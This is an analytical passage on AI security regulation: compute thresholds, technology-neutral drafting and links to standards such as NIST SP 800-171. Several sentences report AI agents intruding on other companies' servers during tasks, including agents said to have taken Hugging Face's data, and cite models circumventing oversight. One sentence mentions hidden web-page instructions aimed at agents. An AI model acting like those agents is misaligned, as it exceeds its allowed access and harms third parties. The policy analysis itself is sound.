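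Putting computation at use (U) into a statute would be hard. Training computation (T) is fixed once training ends, but U changes with every request, and a customer rather than the developer may choose it. SB 53 directs California's officials to prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. A measure that includes U does badly on all three. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs. He rates twenty ways of governing computation at use and finds that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production, but none is adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade it.

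A threshold can also become too broad over time, covering models that nobody needs to worry about. In December 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10²⁵ training run at tens of millions of euros. If that cost was €40 million and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost €1.25 million by 2034, which a university department or a medium-sized firm might be able to pay. Their models would be ordinary by then, but each would still face the duties for systemic risk unless its maker successfully contested the presumption.

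The thresholds stay fixed while the computation used to train leading models grows. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that computation has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, which is the whole difference between the European and American thresholds. If leading models reached 10²⁶ operations today, they would reach about 10²⁹ in five years, and the states' threshold for "frontier" models would be a thousandth of that.

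The revenue test in the state laws softens this. A small company that crosses 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. The test also lets a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue train a frontier model without any duty to protect the weights. In the statute's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that more legislation may then be necessary.

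### Lists of named attacks

Article 15 lists data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". Several features protect this list from becoming outdated, although such lists look like the part of a law most likely to do so.

The EU AI Act's list of attacks classifies them mainly by where they enter and barely mentions technique. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that unwanted changes in a model's output come from factors affecting the model, its inputs or its training data, and new attacks are likely to use one of those routes. For example, an attacker who hides instructions in a web page for an agent to read is supplying an input designed to cause a mistake. The list also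 isn't exhaustive. A company that suffers an unlisted kind of attack cannot defend itself by pointing to the list, because the general duty to resist outsiders still applies.

Every attack listed in Article 15 targets the model or its data, and none starts from the AI system. The general duty in the same paragraph likewise concerns "unauthorised third parties". In the 2026 break-ins, the attacks came from AI systems. A high-risk system that resisted every listed attack could still break into another company's servers while carrying out its task. Article 15 separately requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, but it would be a stretch to treat a deliberate intrusion as an error.

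This gap complicates the case for technology-neutral rules. It comes from the idea, much older than AI, that security means keeping intruders out. The state laws' reference to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" and Recital 115's "circumvention of safety measures" come closest to describing the 2026 incidents, and both are AI-specific. To write those phrases, the drafters had to think about how AI differs from other software.

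### Powers to revise, and whether anyone has used them

All four legislatures expected their definitions to age and provided for revision. They differ in who can make the change.

| Law | Who reviews | What they can do | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | European Commission | Change the threshold | None |
| California | Department of Technology | Recommend new definitions to the legislature | 1 January 2027 |
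| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Recommend updates | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency | Recommend updates | 1 January 2029 |

The Commission has the strongest power to update the threshold. Article 51 directs it to do so by delegated act, a binding measure that doesn't require a whole new law, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Act's official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 includes other amendments from the Digital Omnibus package, but the threshold is still 10²⁵. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, it grew about sixteenfold between the Act's adoption in June 2024 and the summer of 2026.

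This doesn't prove neglect, since the Commission may believe that models of GPT-4's size still deserve attention. It can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold individually, without waiting for a general amendment. The state laws have no equivalent. A model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, however capable it is.

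The state reviews have not changed anything yet. California's first recommendations are due within weeks, and the other two laws do not take effect until January 2027. Each legislature will still have to pass a bill to act on the recommendations. New York's office can issue rules to implement its law and consider extra reporting requirements, but the statute does not expressly allow it to change the threshold. Illinois's definition will have been in force for two years before its agency must comment on it, long enough for another sixteenfold increase at the historical rate.

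The companies' own frameworks are likely to change soonest. Each large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. A company that wants to keep up with new attacks can therefore update its security measures without any action by the legislature. It can also use the same procedure to lower its standards, as long as it publishes its reasons.

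### The case for triggers that name AI

Supporters of these laws can accept most of the criticism of thresholds and still defend them because they keep the burden on a few large companies. California's legislature called in its findings for legislation that follows the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the Commission observed in 2024 that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. These companies are also the best able to pay, and New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the laws.

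Caputo, a critic of thresholds, still values this narrowness. Tying the rules to large training runs has kept regulation fairly light and away from ordinary users. He worries that without this convenient marker, regulators will write rules that are either ineffective or overbearing. He also argues that a rule needs some specificity to mean anything, though too much becomes a trap.

A threshold also makes security duties predictable. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act expects companies to know before a model is finished that it will exceed the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. Companies can therefore budget for security in advance. If the trigger were danger alone, every software company with a powerful product would have to guess whether a court would later consider it dangerous.

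The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees with the EFF that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, but reaches a different conclusion, that mandatory transparency, as in the three state laws, is the right starting point. When a law combines an AI-specific trigger with an open-ended duty, only the trigger needs frequent attention, and replacing one number is much less work than rewriting a list of security controls.

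The defence of narrow coverage is weakest if dangerous abilities spread. Such coverage is sensible and imposes little burden while only a few companies can build models that are good at breaking into computers. If a firm with modest revenue can get similar results by running a smaller model with a great deal of computation, the law will miss some of the companies the legislature most wanted to cover. Ansari suggests treating the training threshold as a first screen that picks out models for closer examination, and using other tools for what happens after training. Article 51 is already close to this, since the threshold creates a presumption that the company can rebut, and the Commission can add models that fall below it. The drawback is that officials have to examine individual models and defend their choices, which is the work a fixed threshold was supposed to spare them.

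## Do technology-neutral laws in fact last longer?

The laws on frontier AI are too new for us to know how quickly their triggers will become outdated. But lawyers debated technology neutrality long before chatbots, mostly in telecommunications, copyright and electronic commerce, and some of the statutes they debated are now decades old. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, traces the principle in European Union law to a 2002 directive on electronic communications networks.

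A law can last by staying on the books, by going without amendment, or by continuing to serve its purpose. It can do one of these but not another, and scholars who disagree about neutrality often mean different things by "last."

### The case for neutral drafting

Supporters of neutrality make three claims for it. The first is that it stops the state from favouring one technology. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) explain that in telecoms law, the principle leaves the market to decide which technologies succeed. Ojanen's example is emissions trading, which rewards companies for cutting carbon emissions without telling them how. If the law instead required every factory to fit a certain filter, a company with a better method would still have to buy the filter.

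This is mainly an argument about competition, and its supporters may not want the same thing as people who want laws to last. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that advocates use the term in several different senses. Ojanen takes two of them from Reed, a law that lasts and a law that leaves room for innovation, and observes that they conflict. People who want a law to last want it to cover new products, while people who want room for innovation would often prefer that it didn't.

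The second claim is that general wording spares legislators frequent amendments. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, whose 2007 article Ojanen summarises, identified four problems that technological change can cause for the law. Society may need a new law, people may not know how an old one applies, a law may cover too much or too little, or it may become obsolete. General wording helps most with the last two. Suppose one statute protects "telephone calls" from eavesdropping and another protects "private communications". The second covers email without amendment, but it adds uncertainty because a judge must decide whether a customer's exchange with a company's chatbot is a private communication. Neither statute helps if a new technology causes a harm unrelated to eavesdropping.

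Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a much stronger version of this argument. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to deepfakes, in which wonder at a new technology turns to fear, fear leads to legislation, and "bespoke but brittle rules" replace long-standing legal principles. He is wary of new technology laws in general, whereas the EFF wants Congress to legislate if it can base the law on established practice.

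US copyright law is a difficult case for the view that neutral laws need little amendment. Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* points out that the law has been structured around neutral default rules for four decades, yet Congress has revised it many times and it has treated equivalent technologies inconsistently. A defender of neutrality could reply that film studios and record companies lobby hard and would have won amendments however Congress had worded the Act. That may well be true, but then a neutral law that is rarely amended may have lasted because nobody with enough money wanted it changed, and its wording would deserve less of the credit.

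### Dodging a specific rule

The third claim is that neutral wording leaves fewer ways round a rule. The law professor Dan Burk uses the term "perverse innovation" for inventions whose purpose is to get round a regulation. His main example is the EU's treatment of genetically modified crops.

The EU's 1990 directive began with a general definition that covered any organism whose genetic material someone had altered in a way that does not occur naturally. An annex then sorted techniques into lists, and by doing so the EU chose to regulate particular techniques, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide*. The directive strictly controlled recombinant DNA technology, which makes targeted changes to genes, but exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants.

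According to Burk's *Perverse Innovation* (2015), the EU then approved only one application to plant a recombinant crop in two decades, and seed producers turned to mutagenesis to get traits such as herbicide tolerance. Burk thinks the switch may have made matters worse, because mutagenesis causes many random genetic changes, while recombinant methods make a few deliberate ones. Some mutagenic crops had to be withdrawn from the market after their levels of natural toxins rose.

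However, Inf’OGM, a French group that campaigns on the subject, found from the drafting history that the European Commission's original proposal already left out techniques with a long record of safe use on crops and livestock. In 1988 an advisory committee complained that the definition was not specific enough, and its opinion contains the first mention of mutagenesis. So lawmakers left this gap on purpose, and breeders mostly used an old method rather than inventing a new one. The rule still failed in the way Burk describes, since it pushed breeders towards a technique that it did not control.

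Newer gene-editing methods then exposed the opposite fault. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that organisms made by mutagenesis are genetically modified organisms, and that the directive exempts only long-used techniques with a good safety record (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). Irradiated seed stayed exempt, while precise edits to a plant's own genes were subject to the full rules.

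The EU finally changed course on 17 June 2026, with what Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the most radical change to these rules in three decades. According to the Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, regulators will now judge gene-edited plants by the characteristics of the final plant instead of how it was made. Plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional, unless they tolerate herbicides or make insecticides. The new law still applies only to plants made with certain techniques, so it remains partly technology-specific.

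People look for ways around generally worded laws too. Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016) mentions Grokster, a file-sharing service designed to avoid the copyright liability that had brought down Napster, and Aereo, which built an elaborate system of antennas to exploit a gap in copyright law. Both lost in court. Chrysler did better with the PT Cruiser, whose shape qualified it for US light-truck rules instead of passenger-car rules. A category with measurable limits is easier to evade than a general principle that a court can apply to the substance of what a company is doing.

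Burk doubts that regulators can ever close all such gaps, and suggests borrowing a doctrine from patent law, under which a rival who swaps one part of an invention for a known substitute still infringes the patent. If a law ordered AI developers to keep hacking tests off "the public internet", a company that connected its tests to a partner's network that was itself online would comply with the wording. A rule about known substitutes would still treat this as a violation.

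### Electronic signatures

Electronic signatures allow a closer comparison, because US lawmakers tried both approaches to the same problem within five years.

Utah passed the first state law on digital signatures in early 1995, and other states copied it, according to Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked*. The law was built around one method, public-key cryptography. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the document, and anyone can check the code with the signer's matching public key. To rely on the code, the recipient must know who owns the public key, so a company called a certification authority confirms this. Utah's law provided for licensing these authorities, as did much of the legislation that followed, according to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation*.

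Utah legislators soon had to revise the state's digital signature law, and they repealed and re-enacted parts of it in 1996. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) released a state agency from its duty to act as a certification authority. In the same year Utah also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that favours no particular method of signing. In March 2006 the governor signed the repeal of the digital signature law, which had lasted eleven years. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* describes the repealed law as a comprehensive, first-of-its-kind statute.

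Congress passed a technology-neutral law on electronic signatures, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. The official text, GovInfo's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, opens with a general rule that nobody may refuse legal effect to a signature or contract merely because it is electronic. A click, a typed name and a cryptographic code can all qualify as signatures. States that write alternative rules may not require a specific technology or give it "greater legal status or effect", though they may specify one for their own purchases. E-SIGN is still in force after 26 years.

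The technology-neutral law has lasted much longer, but two statutes are a small sample. Utah's law failed because its system of licences and a state-run authority became outdated, although the public-key signatures it covered still protect web traffic and software updates. The new federal bar on favouring one method may also have hastened the law's end.

E-SIGN also had an easier task. Utah tried to establish which signatures people could trust, whereas Congress mostly told them not to reject a signature for being electronic. Where reliability mattered, Congress relaxed its neutrality by letting agencies set performance standards for the accuracy and integrity of electronic records, despite the ban on favouring a technology. In *The Electronic Signatures Act*, Freedman (2001) found the Act's provisions confusing and its standards inconsistent with one another. The Act has lasted despite that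 criticism, but a law on AI security would have to do more, because companies need to know what counts as adequate protection.

### What general wording costs

*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) examines electronic signatures, the secrecy of communications and the misuse of devices in cybercrime. It concludes that legislation should be abstract enough about technology to last, but clear enough that people can tell what it requires of them.

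Broadly worded laws can also rest on unstated assumptions about the technology. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, found several in recent American bills. New Mexico's HB 60 defines AI broadly enough to cover anything that generates content, decisions or predictions. But it requires disclosing the owners of the data sets and the "factors in the data" behind an output. This requirement makes sense for a program that scores loan applications using a known table of incomes and debts, but hardly for a chatbot trained on a large share of the internet.

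Testing duties have the same problem. An evaluator can check a loan-scoring program against past loans with known outcomes, and a second evaluator can repeat the check. Wang and colleagues explain that general-purpose models have no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities instead. Those measurements are often poor predictors of performance in real use. A law requiring every AI system to "perform its intended function accurately" would look technology-neutral, but its drafters would have had systems like the loan-scoring program in mind.

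Another drawback is that someone other than the legislature ends up deciding what the law means. Leenes, a Dutch professor of technology regulation, recalls how the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether the law protected electricity as property. The court reasoned that the provision's purpose was to protect people's assets, and that electricity is an asset because it has value and people can control, transfer and accumulate it. The old wording survived only because judges reinterpreted it, and until they did, people had to guess whether it covered electricity.

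Companies face the same guesswork, and *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) notes that it is hardest on small firms. To reduce it, some neutral regulations list examples of technology that will satisfy them, but those examples need updating just as technology-specific rules do.

In a 2010 article on surveillance law, which Ojanen cites, the US law professor Paul Ohm argues that technology-specific laws are often desirable because they go out of date, which gives legislatures regular occasion to reconsider them. If a statute allows the police to intercept only one kind of message, they must ask elected representatives for the power to intercept another. A neutral statute would extend the power to new kinds of message automatically, and the public might not notice.

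Ohm's argument depends on legislators revisiting their laws. A law that names a dated technology gives them a reason to do so but no deadline, and the European Commission's unrevised computing threshold shows that officials can leave a specific number alone for years. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, does impose a deadline, but the law could then lapse simply because the legislature is busy. In her interview with The Regulatory Review, Ilona Cohen warned that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would expire at the end of January unless Congress acted, and that without its legal protections companies might hesitate to share what they know about attacks.

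Ohm's argument is also stronger for police powers than for security duties. An outdated surveillance law leaves the police with less power than they might like but lets citizens keep their privacy in the meantime, while an outdated security duty leaves the public unprotected until someone updates it.

### The AI Act as a test

In a qualitative study in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Ojanen examined whether technology neutrality made the AI Act more durable. The study covered nine documents that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing. They were the final Act, the Commission's 2021 draft, its published questions and answers, a page from the European Parliament, a draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a joint paper from the French, German and Italian governments, two statements from industry or its allies, and one from civil society groups. Ojanen compared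 how each described neutrality, then assessed the Act on three factors that earlier scholars had linked to lasting regulation.

The first factor is whether the law's scope can cover new technology. The Act's broad definition of AI did well on this factor. Industry had pressed for a narrower definition covering only machine learning, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued for this on grounds of technology neutrality. Ojanen finds that odd, since a rule that singles out one technique is technology-specific.

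The draft AI Act regulated AI by its intended use, a seemingly neutral approach, and did not address general-purpose models. This became a weakness when ChatGPT was released in late 2022, because people could use its underlying model for almost anything. France, Germany and Italy resisted separate rules for such models, saying the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", but the final text included them. Ojanen concludes that this departure from neutrality widened the Act's scope, and that without it the Act would have been severely outdated.

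The second factor is how well the law anticipates risk. The Act sorts systems by how dangerous their use is, which should let it cover risks from new technology. But it relies on industry-led standards bodies to turn general requirements into technical detail, and companies that report on their own risks have reason to under-report them. Companies must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks, a standard poorly suited to abilities that surprise even a model's developers. The Commission can add new kinds of high-risk system to the Act's list, but only in areas the list already covers.

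The third factor is whether the arrangements for enforcing and updating the law will last. Ojanen is more positive about this one, because the Commission can amend parts of the Act and must review it regularly. The drawback is that officials and standards bodies make decisions that parliament might otherwise have made. Ojanen would use both neutral and specific provisions, and sees sunset clauses as one way to involve parliaments again.

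The finding about general-purpose models challenges the idea that specific rules always cover less. But it rests on one scholar's reading of a law that had been in force for about a year, and the article acknowledges that the Act's durability is only potential until regulators enforce it. The nine documents are good evidence of how governments and lobbyists talk about neutrality, but they cannot show whether the Act will work in 2035.

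The study also measures durability partly by scope, and a law can cover a great deal without achieving much. Wang and colleagues object to rules aimed at general-purpose models for this reason. They argue that such models share few features except technical ones like size and computing power, so the rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate uses and impacts instead, which is close to what the Commission first proposed. Their objection is weaker for security than for bias or copyright, because stealing a model's weights is the same loss whatever customers do with the model.

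The AI Act is a law about AI, however neutral its definition, so the episode of 2022 is better evidence about how to write such a law than about whether to write one. One reading is that the drafters chose the wrong general feature. They assumed that every AI system had an intended use, which proved false within two years.

### When neutrality helps

Koops's criteria for how abstract a law should be include its goal, how unstable the technology is, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is to interpret the text. How well a duty lasts depends heavily on whether new technology changes the harm or only the means of causing it.

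Neutral wording helps when the harm stays the same but the means change. Carbon dioxide warms the planet whatever machine emits it, so a law can limit tonnes emitted without specifying the machine. Theft of model weights is the same harm whether the thief bribes an employee or exploits a server flaw, so a duty to prevent it can outlast both methods. The AI Act's first draft did not have a stable harm to address, because general-purpose models brought risks that could not be defined by a single intended use. Lawmakers who expect AI to keep changing the harm as well as the means should expect to amend even the most neutral law.

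## How can a law tie a duty to a security standard?

A legislature can avoid repeatedly amending a security law by leaving the technical detail to a standard that another body maintains. For example, it might require AI developers to meet ISO/IEC 27001 and rely on ISO to update the standard as attacks change. The wording that links the law to the standard determines who can change the duty and who can object to a change. Lawmakers commonly use five techniques to make this link.

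| Technique | Who updates the duty | How fast | Where people can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static reference | The legislature or agency that wrote the law | Often years | In the legislative or rulemaking process |
| Dynamic reference | The standards body | Immediately, unless the law allows a transition | In the standards body's drafting process |
| Adoption by an agency | The agency | Often years, unless the statute sets a deadline | In public comments, then in court |
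| Safe harbour | The standards body, for companies that want protection | Six months to a year in some US states | In a lawsuit after a breach |
| EU presumption of conformity | European standards bodies, with the Commission's approval | When the Commission publishes a notice | Through a formal objection, or in the EU courts |

### Fixed and current editions

A static reference makes one fixed edition of a standard part of the law. US agencies do this through "incorporation by reference", which lets them name a document in a regulation instead of reprinting it. The agency proposes a rule naming the edition, takes public comments, and asks the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to approve the reference. According to Title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the outside text then has the force of law. The approval covers only the named edition, so the agency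 must amend its regulation to adopt a later one.

Suppose that in 2014 a legislature had required certain companies to hold a certificate under the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. ISO published a new edition in 2022, adding controls on cloud services, data leakage and monitoring for unusual behaviour, but the law would still require the 2013 edition. Auditors had to move their clients to the new edition by the end of October 2025, so a company would now struggle to find anyone to issue the certificate the law requires. The drafters could have avoided some of this problem by accepting later editions or equivalent measures.

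A dynamic reference requires companies to meet whichever edition of a standard is current. When the standard changes, the duty changes too, without any action by the legislature. Objectors therefore have to act while the standards body is drafting. NIST publishes drafts and takes comments from anyone, whereas ISO works through national member bodies, which makes it harder for a small company or a campaign group to be heard. An objector who loses at ISO may have no government agency decision to challenge.

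### Putting an agency in between

Congress can instead set a goal in a statute and tell an agency to adopt suitable standards by rule. The agency proposes a text, invites comments, responds to the main points and publishes a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. This gives the public more say than a dynamic reference, but it takes time. For example, Congress ordered security standards for health information in 1996, when it passed HIPAA. The health department proposed them in 1998 and finished them in 2003, and most organisations had until 2005 to comply.

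In the strictest AI regime that Mitch and colleagues at RAND outline, a new federal institute in the Department of Commerce would set security standards informed by NIST's work and enforce them on developers of high-risk models. Developers would register their models, assess themselves and submit security plans for the institute to approve. The institute could carry out inspections and simulated attacks, impose penalties and suspend operations. The researchers expect this option to produce the best security and the heaviest burden on industry.

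A law can make revisions to a standard binding unless an agency rejects them, instead of following the usual approach of requiring the agency to adopt each one. US law does this for cots, bath seats and similar products for infants. When a private standards body revises a safety standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has adopted, it notifies the Commission. The revision becomes binding 180 days later, unless the Commission decides within 90 days that it doesn't improve safety.

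### Safe harbours

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a legal defence if they follow a security standard, but doesn't require them to. If thieves steal a retailer's customer records and the customers sue over inadequate security, the retailer can defeat the claim by proving that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a framework on the state's list. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. How extensive the programme must be depends on the company's size, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools.

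This voluntary scheme uses a dynamic reference with a delay. When a standards body revises a listed framework, companies have one year to conform to the new version if they want to keep their protection. Connecticut's 2021 law allows six months and protects companies only from punitive damages. Utah's 2021 law denies its defence to a company that knew about a threat and failed to act in a reasonable time. Texas passed a similar law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Florida's legislature passed a broader version in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, warning that it could leave consumers' data less secure.

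Under these laws, the challenge to a company's compliance usually comes from a victim in court, after the damage. No regulator checks in advance, and a company may choose whichever listed framework suits it best. The protection is worth having only if the company would otherwise face a serious risk of losing a lawsuit, which depends on how courts treat "reasonable security".

A state copying Ohio's law for AI developers would have to rewrite the law's definition of a data breach, which covers only information that the defendant owns or licenses. OpenAI's agents took data belonging to Hugging Face, so Ohio's defence would not help OpenAI against a claim by Hugging Face. Extending the defence to such claims would be risky unless the listed standards dealt properly with dangerous tests, because a developer could otherwise escape liability by showing that it had protected its own files well.

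### The EU's presumption of conformity

The European Union also keeps standards voluntary, but regulators are involved from the beginning. The process has four steps:

1. The legislature writes broad requirements, such as the AI Act's rule that high-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter them.
2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write technical standards that fulfil those requirements.
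3. Committees of experts draft the standards. If the Commission is satisfied with one, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, making it a "harmonised standard".
4. Authorities must presume that a company that meets the harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise.

A company can use other methods, but it then has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption. The presumption applies to the edition that the Commission has cited, so a new edition does not carry it until the Commission publishes another notice. This is slower than a dynamic reference but quicker than amending an act. If a government or the European Parliament thinks a standard falls short, it can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect.

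The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, both rely on this system, according to a May 2025 column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The column gave August 2025 as the expected delivery date for the European bodies' standards, but they missed it. A general requirement can bind a company before there is a standard showing how to meet it. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, though, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and a company that follows those also gets the presumption.

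### The Pentagon's clause

DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Pentagon's purchasing rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement), shows what can happen when a standard cited by dynamic reference is substantially revised. The clause requires contractors to protect sensitive but unclassified defence information and to pass that duty on to subcontractors that handle it.

The Pentagon began by listing specific controls in the clause itself. The November 2013 version, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding of unclassified controlled technical information* (2014), contained a table of controls selected from SP 800-53. A contractor that left one out had to explain in writing why it didn't apply or how another measure gave equivalent protection. The Pentagon would have had to amend the regulation to change the table.

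In 2015 the Pentagon replaced the list with a reference to SP 800-171, a NIST standard for organisations outside government that hold sensitive government information. The clause, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), required contractors to meet the edition "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued" (the solicitation is the government's invitation to bid). A new edition therefore applied only to contracts whose invitations to bid came after it took effect. Contractors could ask the Pentagon to accept an equally effective alternative. The standard was a minimum, because contractors had to add further measures where they reasonably judged them necessary.

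For several years this caused few problems, partly because the standard hardly changed. Revision 2 was the current edition from February 2020 and kept the previous edition's security requirements, according to *A Sigh of Relief*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Revision 3 was the first real test of this approach. It has fewer controls than Revision 2 but more points for assessors to check, and it adds controls on suppliers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

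Revision 3 also included "organization-defined parameters", which are blanks for values such as a minimum password length or the time before an idle session ends. The Pentagon objected to these while NIST was drafting, but NIST kept them. In comments that appear in the law firm Wiley's *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), the Pentagon argued that government agencies know too little about a contractor's systems to fill in most of the blanks, and that different agencies would choose conflicting values for the same network. It also said it could not fill them in separately for some 100,000 contracts a year.

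On 2 May 2024, twelve days before NIST published Revision 3, the Pentagon issued a "class deviation", which told its contracting officers to replace the standard clause with one that named Revision 2 and had no expiry date. Without it, a company that bid on one contract advertised on 1 May and another advertised on 15 May might have had to meet Revision 2 for the first and Revision 3 for the second, on the same network. The Pentagon said that industry needed time for a more deliberate transition and that the Pentagon needed time to prepare its own supporting arrangements.

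Contractors had reason to be relieved that the Pentagon named Revision 2. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* (2024), a notice to the company's suppliers, accepts that the requirements should evolve as threats change, but calls the move to Revision 3 a significant undertaking for the industry. Wiley's lawyers, who had long doubted that the clause's dynamic reference was lawful, noted that naming Revision 2 also spared the Pentagon a possible court challenge.

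### Two and a half years on Revision 2

The Pentagon then made Revision 2 harder to replace by tying its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to it. CMMC checks whether contractors meet the requirements they have promised to meet. Its rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that October, fixed the checks to Revision 2's 110 requirements. For many contracts, the rule provided for independent assessors to inspect the contractor every three years. For some of the most sensitive work, it added 24 requirements from a specific edition of another NIST document.

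An edition of a standard is harder to replace once inspections depend on it. ComplianceForge's *NIST 800-171 Update For 32 CFR Part 170* (2024) reports that the Pentagon kept Revision 2 to give contractors time to prepare for Revision 3 and assessors time to learn to inspect against it. The company, which sells compliance documents, objected that under White House policy Revision 2 would count as a deprecated standard by May 2025. The Pentagon said it would adopt Revision 3 through further rulemaking. That could also be slow, since the CMMC rule had taken nearly five years, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

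The Pentagon prepared for the change by publishing its own values for Revision 3's blanks in April 2025, according to Vivid Technical's *NIST 800-171 Rev 3* (2026). Choosing one set of values for its contracts let it work with a feature it had opposed. In July 2026, *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2026) reported that the government planned an amendment setting a deadline and a transition period for moving to Revision 3. The government's agenda had listed that month as the target for publishing the proposal. Reinhart's *CMMC and NIST Rev 3 What Defense Contractors Should Know*, a guide from a company that sells compliance services, reports that the date passed without the rule appearing.

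On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made independent assessments mandatory for many contracts from November, and set up a task force to reform the programme. The Pentagon said that the existing self-assessments remained in place. A survey reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* found that about 78% of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it, while about 22% had delayed or slowed down. Redspin, which ran the survey, has its own certified assessors, so it has an interest in the result. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme.

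Civilian agencies may require Revision 3 before the Pentagon does. On 23 June 2026 the council that writes the government-wide purchasing rules proposed a clause requiring Revision 3 of contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information. Cozen O'Connor's *Start Spreading the News* (2026) points out that this, too, is a fixed reference, so contractors would not have to follow later NIST revisions until the council amended the rule. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) predicts that the Pentagon will follow in a separate rulemaking.

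Until it does, a company working for both kinds of agency could face two editions of the same standard. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, asked the government to choose one, arguing that multiple standards for the same type of information raise costs and are especially hard on small businesses. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education, made a narrower request, that the applicable edition be settled for each award.

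### What the two kinds of reference cost

The drawback of the static reference is delay. In December 2026 defence contractors are still working to Revision 2, which NIST replaced with Revision 3 in May 2024, and they are not obliged to adopt Revision 3's new controls on suppliers. Nobody has measured how much this has weakened security. Most of Revision 2 concerns measures that remain sensible, such as limiting access and keeping records of activity, and a contractor that met all of it would probably be better protected than one that half-finished Revision 3. The delay would matter more if attackers began to rely on a weakness that only Revision 3 addressed.

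A dynamic reference gives the body that publishes the standard control over the duty. If the Pentagon had left its clause alone, a publication decision by NIST, which is part of another department, would have changed the obligations in tens of thousands of new defence contracts. NIST had already rejected the Pentagon's objections to a central feature of the standard. The Pentagon could prevent the change in a day because the clause was its own. If Congress had written the dynamic reference into a statute, the Pentagon would have needed a statutory power to suspend it, or a new act.

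The episode also bears on the Cato Institute's point that NIST's guidance works well because it is optional. Legal force did not deter NIST from making a change that a powerful agency disliked, but the agency refused to follow it. For an AI law, this suggests that lawmakers should worry about how a standard is written and also about what happens between its publication and its adoption.

Under the infant-product method, the new edition would have become binding around 10 November 2024 if NIST had notified the Pentagon on the day it published Revision 3 and the Pentagon had not objected by mid-August. The Pentagon might well have objected, given its view of the blanks, but it would have had to do so by that deadline. Under the class deviation, the old edition stays in place indefinitely if the Pentagon does nothing.

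The Pentagon's example is also limited because the Pentagon was acting as a customer, and companies that didn't want its contracts could ignore the clause. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, want governments to recognise effective private standards in a similar way, through purchasing requirements or regulatory guidance. Mitch and colleagues warn that rules based on federal purchasing cover only developers who want to sell to the government, and that strict requirements may discourage them from taking part. A statute covers everyone who meets its conditions, but it raises harder questions about who may write the law.

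### Who is allowed to write the law

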